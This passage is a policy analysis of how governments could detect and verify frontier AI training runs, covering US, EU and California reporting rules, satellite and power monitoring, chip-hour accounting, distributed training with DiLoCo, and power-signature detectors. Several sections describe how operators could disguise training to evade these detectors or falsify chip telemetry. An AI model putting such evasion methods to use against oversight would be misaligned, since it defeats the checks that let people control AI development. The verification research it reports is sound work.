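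AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, still lists the rule as a proposal, and no final rule appears to have followed. The proposal rested partly on a 2021 order about malicious cyber activity, so revoking Biden's AI order removed only part of its legal basis. Even if Commerce revived it, the rule would not cover American customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since used export law to cover foreign customers. In 2009 and again in 2014, it said that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a chip could therefore use the same chip in a data centre in another country. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence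 Technology* (2026) states that the November rule is meant to close this loophole.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, less than a hundredth of the cluster size in the 2024 proposal. Data centres that share work over a network count together, and the rule also applies if an operator takes on such customers after receiving the chips.

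BIS had already attached a similar condition to certain licences for exporting chips to China. Its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. Neither rule requires anyone to report a training run, but both give data-centre operators a strong reason to find out who their large customers are, which a reporting system would also need them to know.

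### Satellite images and electricity records

Rahman thinks that data centres at the frontier are too large and use too much power to hide. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, and a site of that size needs heavy grid connections and a lot of cooling equipment. Epoch AI tracks the largest sites using satellite images, building permits and companies' statements, and can estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. Construction takes many months, so officials can learn of a new site from these images well before any training starts there.

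Electricity suppliers hold more precise data, and American grid authorities already have another reason to want it. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that data centres can add or drop gigawatts of demand in a fraction of a second, which endangers the power system. Infrared images can also show the heat from an undeclared site.

None of this shows what the computers are doing. From outside, a site that trains a new model looks much like one that answers questions from millions of users, and nothing shows who is renting it. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm, so nobody knows how many innocent sites officials would have to investigate for each hidden run they found.

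Small sites are much harder to see. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 150 kilowatts on average. That load wouldn't stand out in an ordinary industrial building.

### Purchases and people

Banks watch for customers who split a large cash deposit into small ones to avoid a reporting limit. Rahman suggests that investigators could look for the same pattern in chip purchases, and thinks that private purchases on the scale of a frontier run are easy to detect in a market economy. This is plausible for a newcomer that suddenly spends $3 billion on hardware. Financial records help much less with a large cloud company, which openly buys far more than that every year and would need only a small part of its machines for a hidden run.

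Employees can fill this gap because they may know a run's purpose as well as its size. How many of them know depends on how the developer arranges the work. A developer using one secure building may need only a small trusted team, but one using hundreds of sites needs people to buy, install and repair equipment at each site.

### Comparing declared runs with known chips

These sources are more useful when officials compare them. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator shows how its chips' time was used and that too little is left over for a forbidden run. Officials could use the same calculation to check a company's reports.

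Suppose officials know from cluster reports and sales records that a company has 60,000 H100s. Over 182 days, these provide 60,000 × 182 × 24 ≈ 262 million chip-hours. The company has declared one run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations. It says that serving customers took 90 million chip-hours, and that experiments, repairs and idle time took 28 million. The number of chip-hours left unexplained depends on how efficiently the chips worked during the declared run.

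| Millions of chip-hours | At 40% utilisation | At 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 262 | 262 |
| Declared run | 104 | 83 |
| Serving customers | 90 | 90 |
| Experiments, repairs and idle time | 28 | 28 |
| Left over | 40 | 61 |
| Needed for another run of 10^26 | 69 | 56 |

If the company reached 40% utilisation, as it claims, it had enough time left for a run of nearly 6 × 10^25 operations, which is well above the European threshold but too small to be a second run of 10^26. If it actually reached 50%, it had enough time for that second run. Officials would therefore ask for evidence of the utilisation, such as job logs, and check the time spent on customers, which the company could easily exaggerate. An unexplained gap is only a reason to ask questions, since companies waste a lot of computing time for ordinary reasons.

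The comparison fails if the company has chips that officials don't know about, but sales records could reveal them. If the chip maker's records show that the company bought 80,000 H100s, officials would ask where the other 20,000 are. Those chips could provide about 87 million chip-hours in six months, enough for a reportable run. The company might have resold them or still have them in boxes, and an inspector could check either explanation fairly quickly.

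### Training spread over many sites

Most of these methods work best when the chips are in one place. Developers normally put them together because chips that train copies of the same model have to combine their corrections after every step, which requires extremely fast links. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in which each site trains its own copy for many steps before the sites average their results. With compression, this can work over connections slower than 100 megabits per second, an ordinary broadband speed.

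The method wastes computation. The copies drift apart between meetings, and the average of two good models can be worse than either. A small site also has too little memory to hold a large model, so the developer may have to train a small one for far longer than is efficient. Rahman put these losses into a simulator, which in simplified form calculates

effective compute = operations performed × η × χ,

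where η is the fraction that remains after the losses from working apart, and χ is the fraction that remains after the penalty for training a model of the wrong size. In one case the chips perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. With η at 0.39, this equals about 10^26 operations in a single data centre, and with χ at 0.21, the finished model is only about as good as one from an efficient run of 2.1 × 10^25.

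Rahman assumed that no site could have more computing power than 16 H100s, the limit in a proposed treaty that would ban training above 10^24 operations. The simulator gave these costs for reaching three thresholds.

| Threshold reached | Cost of hardware | Efficient run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (proposed treaty) | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (European Union) | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
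| 10^26 (California) | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that this kind of training could defeat every existing or proposed compute threshold, although it is currently too expensive to be attractive. The table supports this for the lower thresholds. At 10^25, training needs a few dozen sites and costs about three times as much as in one data centre, which a determined developer might well accept. At 10^26, it needs several thousand sites. Renting computers for an efficient run of 2.1 × 10^25 would cost about $29 million at the price used earlier, so spending $3.8 billion to get an equally good model would make little sense, even if the owner could reuse the hardware. The penalty is probably somewhat overstated, since developers often train small models for longer to make them cheaper to use, though not normally nearly as far as this case requires.

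The limit of 16 H100s is also far stricter than anything governments have adopted. The BIS proposal would not have covered even single clusters thousands of times larger, and California does not require anyone to report clusters. A company could escape today's rules by using one or several medium-sized data centres instead of thousands of small sites. Scher and Thiergart worry about sites of around 5,000 chips, which seem a more realistic problem at present than sites of 16.

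The simulator's results are least certain for the largest runs. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the European threshold. The main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the simulator extrapolates from these to up to 250 times as many copies. But Covenant-72B did better in several respects than Rahman had assumed, and Google is still improving the method.

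Time is another generous assumption. Rahman allows up to two years for a run, using a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth doing:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. If a run takes longer than T, a developer who starts later with better technology and more money will overtake it. The two-year figure assumes a treaty that has slowed progress greatly. At recent growth rates the answer is about four and a half months, and finishing the same work in that time takes more than five times as many chips. Rahman argues that shorter runs would still be feasible, but more chips also mean more purchases, sites and staff for investigators to find.

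Rahman's ratings of possible countermeasures are judgements rather than test results.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
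| Cluster limits based on memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends the last four. Existing definitions of a cluster are based only on computing speed, but a site's memory determines how large a model it can hold. A memory limit would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10^25 operations by about half, and the developer would need roughly five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. Inspections are promising because one site may contain evidence that leads to the others. Rahman cites the inspections under the last American-Russian nuclear arms treaty as a precedent, but it is weaker than it sounds because those inspectors mostly visited bases that the two countries had already declared.

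Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about a somewhat easier problem. They ask how states could check each other's compliance with agreements covering uses of thousands of chips for several months. They divide the task into confirming a state's claims about its declared computing and showing that it has no undeclared computing, including large collections of chips spread across many sites. They think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks, any of which might be enough if fully developed. Three rely on the chips themselves or on devices attached to them. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

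The technical layers need a lot of research before they could resist a determined state. The human layers could start soon, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. Rahman also relies on a combination of methods and thinks no single one would defeat a determined state. Rahman draws on Baker and colleagues' work, so their agreement isn't fully independent.

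### Companies, foreign customers and states

The American government can most easily find unreported runs by American companies, because it can subpoena most of their chip suppliers, landlords, electricity companies, banks and staff. Hiding a frontier run from a government that was actively looking would be difficult. The government is more likely to miss a run because nobody has the job of comparing the records, or because a large company describes a reportable run as a series of experiments.

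When a foreign company rents American computers, its employees and accounts may be beyond the US government's reach, which leaves the cloud provider as the main source of evidence. The provider can see the scale of the work but may not know who the real customer is. Checks on beneficial owners would help more than satellite images, which would show only a well-known American data centre. If the company moves to a provider outside American control, the government may have only the export records for the chips.

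A government can control all of these sources of information about its own training programme. It may own the power company, keep its purchases secret and imprison employees who talk, and China can also use chips that its own companies design. Intelligence agencies would have to find such a programme, and they might succeed, particularly if the site is large. But an American or European reporting rule would not give them authority over it, and they might be unable to publish their evidence without exposing its source.

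### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and agreed to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The IAEA's agreement covered all nuclear material in the country, but its inspectors went to the places Iraq had declared. They uncovered the secret programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, with far wider powers from the United Nations and help from foreign intelligence and a defector.

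The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines and factories that make key parts for enrichment. Inspectors can visit other places at short notice and wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material. But acceptance is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. Outside information has also remained important. An Iranian exile group first publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.

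Cluster reports have the same weakness as the inspections at Tuwaitha, because they direct attention to the sites that owners choose to declare. A chip registry is closer to the protocol's approach of following the supply of essential equipment, and it may work better for chips than for centrifuge parts, since so few factories can make the most advanced chips. Data centre inspectors would find it harder than nuclear inspectors to prove what had happened. Laboratories can detect particles of enriched uranium years later, but a developer can copy a finished model elsewhere and erase the drives, so that inspectors find only ordinary chips.

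## Checking what a known data centre is computing

Once officials know about a data centre, from a cluster report or sales records for example, they still have to find out whether its chips are doing the work the operator describes. In the chip-hour comparison above, the company said it had spent 90 million chip-hours serving customers. Another run of 10^26 operations would take only 69 million, so if the claim is false, the company could have used those chip-hours for a reportable run without disclosing it.

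No reporting rule in force uses any of the methods below. Researchers have designed them mainly for treaties between rival states, in which inspectors can't trust the operator's software or staff.

### Why training shows up in the power supply

Chips that train one model together combine their corrections to the model after every training step. They draw roughly 30% less power while combining the corrections than while calculating them. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the whole site's power draw rises and falls with it. The swings are large enough that grid operators treat them as an engineering problem.

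Serving customers does not produce this rhythm in power use, because requests arrive irregularly and the software keeps adding new ones to the batch and removing finished ones. Inspectors might therefore be able to distinguish training from serving with a meter on the supply cable, without access to the model, the code or customers' data.

### Following the cycle with a meter

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated data centres. The main job in each simulation used 90% of the computing power and was either training or serving customers. Eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background in both cases, so the detector had to find a large training run among small ones.

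The speed of the cycle drifts, because every chip waits for the slowest one, and an overheating chip or a congested link can delay the whole run for hours. The detector therefore follows the cycle as it changes:

1. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
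3. It finds the path through the frames that stays on the strongest fluctuations, with a penalty for every jump in frequency.
4. It raises an alarm if the path's average score exceeds a threshold, which only 1% of five-minute periods without a large training run do.

The third step uses the Viterbi algorithm, which researchers also use to track faint signals in sonar and gravitational-wave data. The detector found every training run with moderate drift and 96% of those with the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with no drift, but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

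The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over half a second or less. Averaging over a full second smooths the cycle away, and detection falls to 32%. Electricity companies usually record consumption over intervals of 15 minutes or longer, so their billing data would be useless for this.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who know how the detector works and change their training to escape it. Only one of the eight approaches in the main test, making the cycle highly irregular, hid more than a quarter of the five-minute periods, and its strongest version hid 73%. But large runs last for weeks, so inspectors can accumulate weak evidence. A test that combined a full day of readings caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day-long check. It missed 26 of the 200 runs, and 25 of those left so little evidence that the test would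 probably never have caught them.

Escaping detection took much more computation, because irregular steps make learning less efficient. In a small experiment with real training, the strongest version of the evasion needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. Another version needed 267% more, and the test caught every run that used it within six hours. An extra 93% would raise the time for a run of 10^26 operations from 69 million chip-hours to 133 million, which is also harder to hide in the accounts. However, the experiment used a model with only 30 million parameters, so the increase for a frontier model could be quite different.

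### What the simulation leaves open

The simulated training is based on published measurements, but companies keep power readings from large sites private, so nobody outside could test the simulation against them. The evidence for the simulated customer traffic is even weaker, because Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves and haven't compared it with real readings. If real traffic is more regular than they assumed, honest operators will set off more alarms.

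Some innocent jobs are regular too. Processing a large batch of documents can produce a steady cycle in power draw, and so can a chip's own power controller. Equipment that smooths a site's power draw, which a site might install to protect the grid, could erase the signal. Inspectors would then need another meter closer to the chips.

Reinforcement learning may be a bigger problem. In the earlier example, generating tokens took about 20 of every 26 operations. Generation uses chips much as serving customers does, so the detector might miss most of the computation in such a run, even though the reporting rules generally count it.

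### Measurements on real chips

Readings from individual chips are more informative, but inspectors need much closer access to get them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200, a newer version of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, serving and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

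They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The software still caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power when a chip updates the weights raised the figure for the fourth disguise to at least 98%.

Nvidia's chips also have built-in sensors for power, temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used them to identify training with 98.2% accuracy on nine kinds of chip. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the disguised jobs that were hardest to detect. Using the sensors adds no overhead, but whoever runs the machine could falsify the readings. The method is therefore much better suited to a cloud company watching its customers than to a government watching the cloud company.

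Both of these methods learn from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the supply current of an H200 GPU doing its declared work, then used a detector that raised an alarm whenever later readings differed from that recording. The detector caught all 188 hidden stretches of training, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

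The original recording is the weak point. If it leaves out some of the declared work, the alarm sounds almost constantly, so inspectors will notice the mistake. If the operator slips training into the recording, the system can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would need to watch closely while the recording is made, and they would need a new one whenever the declared work changed substantially.

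### How many alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when hidden training is rare. If a fraction r of checks involve hidden training, and the detector catches a fraction d of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, then

share of alarms that are real = d × r ÷ [d × r + f × (1 − r)].

Suppose inspectors carry out 10,000 checks, of which ten involve hidden training, so that r is 0.001.

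| Detector | Caught (d) | Wrongly flagged (f) | Real alarms | False alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in sensors | 98.9% | 3.06% | 10 | 306 | 97% |
| Site meter, five minutes | 96% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| Site meter, one day, strongest disguise | 87% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 53% |

The day-long test does best because it gives so few false alarms, even though it is used against the disguise that is hardest to detect. If inspectors ran it every day at 50 large sites, they would get about 18 false alarms a year, which they could investigate by asking for job records. If they acted on every alarm from the five-minute test instead, they would have about 53,000 false alarms a year to investigate.

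False alarms are also a problem for chip-level monitoring, on a larger scale. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 60,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 6,800 an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before reacting.

In practice, false alarms would also cluster, since a site running a harmless job on a regular schedule might set off the detector every day. Inspectors could list each site's known cycles and ignore them, but an operator who learned what was on the list could exploit it.

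### How much hidden work a power reading can rule out

A company might declare a run of 9 × 10^25 operations when the true figure is 2 × 10^26. Inspectors would already expect to find a training cycle at the site, so they could not tell from finding one whether the run crossed the American threshold of 10^26.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked whether a data centre's total energy use could show how much computation it had done. This is difficult because the energy needed for one operation varies widely. On Nvidia's older A100 chip, it varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format and by nearly two with the data. Inspectors have to accept any energy reading that honest work could produce, so an operator whose declared work uses less than that can use the difference for undeclared work.

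Let h be the share of the chips' capacity that the declared work uses. For these chips, when inspectors know the number format of the declared work, the hidden work is at most

β(h) = the smaller of 2.14h + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − h),

again as a share of capacity. The first limit comes from energy. It rises with h because more declared work provides more cover. The second comes from the machine time left over, with a factor of two because hidden work might use a faster number format. The limits meet at h = 0.42, where β is 1.16. In the worst case, then, an energy reading can't exclude hidden work equal to 116% of what the chips could do in the declared format.

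That is an upper limit that a real operator might not be able to reach. But in a trial on an A100 GPU, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity while keeping total energy the same as in a run with no hidden work.

Inspectors could lower the ceiling on hidden work to 0.34 by repeating the declared work on their own chips and measuring its energy use. But they would need to know the clock speed of the operator's chips, which no deployable method can yet establish. Without it, the ceiling stays at about 1. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the chips' idle power lower the ceiling to 0.059. At full speed, a site with 60,000 H100s could perform about 9.4 × 10^26 operations in six months. If the 0.059 ceiling, which is for A100s, also applied to H100s, the site could still hide up to 5.6 × 10^25 operations, more than five times the European threshold.

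The two papers' findings on power metering are compatible because they rely on different measurements. The detection paper uses the timing of fluctuations in power use and calls metering promising, while the paper on covert compute uses only total energy and finds that metering constrains hidden computation only weakly. A fast meter may well reveal training at a site that is supposed only to serve customers, but it can't reliably show how large a declared run was. The size of declared runs is the more common problem for a reporting rule, because the big developers train models openly.

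### Accounting for chip-hours

Chip-hour accounting tracks the amount of computation more directly. The operator keeps a register of every large job, including when it ran and on which chips, and inspectors confirm as many entries as they can by other means.

The company in that example had 262 million chip-hours available, and a training run of 10^26 operations takes 69 million at 40% utilisation. If inspectors can confirm only the 104 million used for the declared run, 158 million remain, enough for two more runs of 10^26 operations. If they can also confirm the 90 million used to serve customers, 68 million remain, just short of what one more run would need.

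For rented chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors use a cloud company's allocation logs, bills and usage data to calculate how much computation each customer received. A company that wanted to disguise its own training run as a customer's would have to invent the customer and its payments as well as the computing job.

Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 operations might take 1.5 × 10^25. Nobody can tell from the totals alone whether the extra 5 × 10^24 operations were repeated calculations or hidden work.

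### Re-running part of a job

Inspectors can confirm a declared training run by repeating small pieces of it. Yonadav Shavit proposed this for AI regulation in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, building on earlier work about proving how someone trained a model. In outline:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records the data and settings used between one save and the next.
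2. The developer gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each save, so that it can't change the record later.
3. The inspectors pick some segments at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust loads the weights from the start of each segment, repeats the training and compares the result with the next save.

A developer might invent segments to explain chip-hours it spent on a hidden run. If a fraction q of the segments is false and inspectors check n segments, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at 10% and n at 30, this is 96%. If the run has 10,000 segments, 30 of them amount to 0.3% of the computation, which would cost about $400,000 for a run of 10^26 operations at the rental price used earlier. Inventing only 1% of the segments would lower the chance of discovery to 26%, but it would free very little computing time.

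Re-running shows that the declared work took place but not that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors still need the chip-hour accounts. The comparison also has to allow for small differences, because chips can round numbers differently when they add them in a different order. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting code and data designed to fool such checks is an unsolved problem.

The developer also has to make its weights and code, which are among its most valuable secrets, available to the trusted computer. Rival states would have to build a machine that neither could secretly tamper with. A domestic regulator has an easier task because it could repeat the segments under supervision at the developer's site.

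Inspectors could use the same approach to confirm that computing was used to serve customers, by repeating a sample of requests and comparing the answers with the recorded ones. They would need a reliable record of the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would create this record by tapping a cluster's network connections, but the device is still a design.

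### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could also make a large training run impractical at a site meant only to serve customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups.

A model with a trillion parameters produces a trillion corrections at each training step, or about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes each. If a group's outside link carried one gigabyte a second, sending the corrections would take more than half an hour, while a step normally takes about a second. The same link could easily carry the model's answers to customers, because text needs little capacity. A group of 128 H100s running at 40% utilisation would need about six years to reach 10^25 operations by itself.

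Inspectors could use network equipment, cameras and visits to enforce limits on the speed of links between groups of chips, and wouldn't have to see any code. However, services that handle images or video need faster links, and methods such as DiLoCo let groups train a model together while exchanging updates far less often. The limits would also constrain reinforcement learning less, because separate groups could generate training data without fast links between them.

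*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, includes limits of this kind and would require operators to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check adequately. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that this last resort makes known sites easier to control than hidden ones. Switching off chips is a plausible remedy under a treaty to prevent catastrophe, but far too drastic for a dispute over a company's report.

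### Features built into chips

The H100 already has counters for operations and network traffic. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an operator who controls the firmware may be able to alter the readings.

Attestation would be more secure. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. The chip checks at start-up that its firmware is genuine, then uses the key to sign a statement about the software it is running. Inspectors can verify the signature without seeing the software. According to Ansari, current versions can't cover jobs that run on many chips, as all frontier training runs do, although Nvidia has said it plans to add this.

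Another proposal puts a separate secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could count operations or block connections to unapproved chips, and some versions might fit existing hardware. Metering built into the AI chip would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips had it. If work started now, enough chips would have it between 2032 and 2034.

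### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each method would take to develop, and Ansari rated their readiness in April 2026.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising work from power and similar readings | Under 2 years, using recordings of permitted work | Usable now for rough detection; identifying AI work needs more engineering |
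| Records of chip use | Under 1 year | Cloud companies' records are usable now |
| Re-running part of a job | 1 to 5 years | Needs research |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Speculative if built into chips |
| Secure processor beside each chip | 2 to 5 years | Needs research |

Baker and colleagues had also concluded in 2025 that the technical methods needed a lot of research. There has been progress since then, but only on a small scale. The experiments with power readings described above covered at most eight chips at a time, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

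A government supervising its own companies may not need to wait for most of this technology. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors with enough access could read the code the chips are running. Inspectors could also compare the job scheduler's records with customers' bills and question the engineers. For a domestic reporting rule, a right to inspect these records would probably achieve more in the next few years than meters or new chips.

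## What a report tells officials and whether they can use it

In the calculation above, officials had an even chance of recognising the danger in a run they had learned about. Whether that is realistic depends on what developers must report and who reads the reports.

### One report under the BIS proposal

Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations from June 1 to September 20. Under the proposal in the Federal Register, the company would first email BIS by April 15 to identify the planned run. BIS would then ask about the company's training plans, its security, who owns the model's weights, the red-team results and anything else that bears on safety or national security.

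The table assumes that BIS takes about two weeks to send its questions and finds the first set of answers incomplete.

| Date | What the company sends | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|
| April 15 | Email about the planned run | A run above 10^26 operations is coming |
| May 31 | Answers, 30 days after the questions | Security plans and ownership, but no test results |
| June 24 | Corrections, 14 days after BIS asks for them | Details missing from the first answers |
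| July 8 | Clarifications, seven days after BIS asks for them | What unclear answers meant |
| July 15 | Second email | The run is under way |
| October 15 | Third email | The run has finished |
| November 30 | Answers to new questions | Red-team results and safeguards |

Officials would hear about the run seven months before they saw any evidence of what the model could do. The wait could have been longer, because the proposal set deadlines for companies but none for BIS to send its questions.

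The proposal also didn't require companies to run any tests. BIS wanted the results of any red-team testing a company had done, so a company that tested little would have had little to report. Sparse results can be a warning sign, but only an official who knows what thorough testing looks like would recognize it.

### What the number of operations leaves out

The notification that Europe requires within two weeks contains less. Under the European Commission's published text of Article 52, a provider must include the information needed to show that its model meets the threshold, which is essentially an estimate of training compute. The provider must discuss the model's risks only if it wants to argue that the model is an exception.

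The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets the rest in other ways. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice send it a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market. The office can also demand information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which went out on August 24, 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

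California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. The developer writes both the assessment and the summary. A company could report that it judged the risk of its own staff's use of a model leading to a loss of control to be low, but the state couldn't check that judgement without the underlying tests.

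| | BIS proposal | EU notification | California summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a run | Yes, usually in advance | Yes | Only indirectly, once staff use the model |
| Size of the run | Above 10^26; BIS could ask for more | Yes | No |
| What the model can do | Test results, if the company has any | Only if the provider claims an exception | The developer's own summary |
| Whether safeguards work | Test results, if the company has any | Only if the provider claims an exception | The developer's own summary |

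Officials can still use a compute figure to identify which company to watch and estimate how many chips the run needs. They can then book testers and computing time before the model exists.

Suppose two companies each report a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. One removes papers on dangerous pathogens from its training data, and the other adds thousands of laboratory protocols because it wants to sell the model to drug companies. Their notices would give the same number. They would also look the same if one company's safeguards stopped nearly every dangerous request and the other's failed against a simple trick.

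### When a report could change a decision

Information helps an official choose only if some possible answer would lead to a different choice. Suppose an official can order independent tests of a newly reported model. The tests cost $10 million, including the cost of any delay, and always reveal a dangerous model in time to prevent the harm. A dangerous model that nobody tests causes $500 million of harm. All the numbers here are illustrative. The tests are worth ordering if

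p × $500 million > $10 million,

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous. The break-even point is therefore 2%.

Suppose also that 1% of runs of this size produce a dangerous model. Without more information, the official orders no tests, and the expected loss is $5 million per model. Learning that the run used 3 × 10^26 operations rather than 2 × 10^26 might raise p to 1.2%. That is still below 2%, so the official would still order no tests, and the extra detail is worth nothing for this decision.

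Red-team results could be worth much more. If 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones produce worrying results, the probability that a model with worrying results is dangerous is

(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 7.5%.

The official now orders tests whenever the results are worrying, which is the case for 10.7% of models. These tests cost an average of about $1.1 million per reported model. Reassuring results lower p to about 0.2%, so the official skips the tests. One model in 500 is dangerous despite reassuring results, which adds an expected loss of $1 million per reported model. The total is about $2.1 million instead of $5 million, so the results are worth about $2.9 million per model.

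This value falls quickly if developers test less thoroughly or describe their findings more favorably. In the table, the rate for harmless models is fixed at 10%.

| Dangerous models that produce worrying results | Probability of danger after worrying results | Value of the results per model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5% | $2.9 million |
| 40% | 3.9% | $1.0 million |
| 20% | Just under 2% | Zero |

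In the last row, a dangerous model is still twice as likely as a harmless one to produce worrying results. But the official would be right to ignore those results, because they never raise p above the break-even point.

The laws described earlier address much larger harms. If a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm, testing is worthwhile whenever p, the probability that the model is dangerous, exceeds 0.1%. Even reassuring results from the developer leave p above that level, so the official should test every reported model. Simply being told that a run exists is then very valuable, because officials can't test a model they don't know about. The developer's results mainly help testers decide where to look first. A government that takes catastrophic risk seriously may therefore need a short report and a large testing staff more than a long report.

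### Relying on the developer's own tests

For now, most of what officials could learn about a new model's dangers comes from the company that wants to sell it. The company decides what to test, how much effort to put into the tests and how to describe the results.

Even honest test results can mislead officials. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon and every attempt fails. When n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (at 95% confidence), which here is 0.3%. At that rate, about 300 of 100,000 similar attempts would succeed. Real attackers may succeed more often, because they learn from failures and share any trick that works. An official who reads only "no successful attacks" can't tell whether the company made 50 attempts or 50,000, or whether the testers knew any biology.

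Independent testers can fill some of these gaps. The main one in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that tests models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers can use these to learn what a model can do, then test the ordinary version to see how much of that the safeguards block.

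Outside testers still depend on the company for access and for explanations of what they find, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how fragile this arrangement can be. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The article also reports that the researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety.

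Korbak said the reason given for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI itself had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

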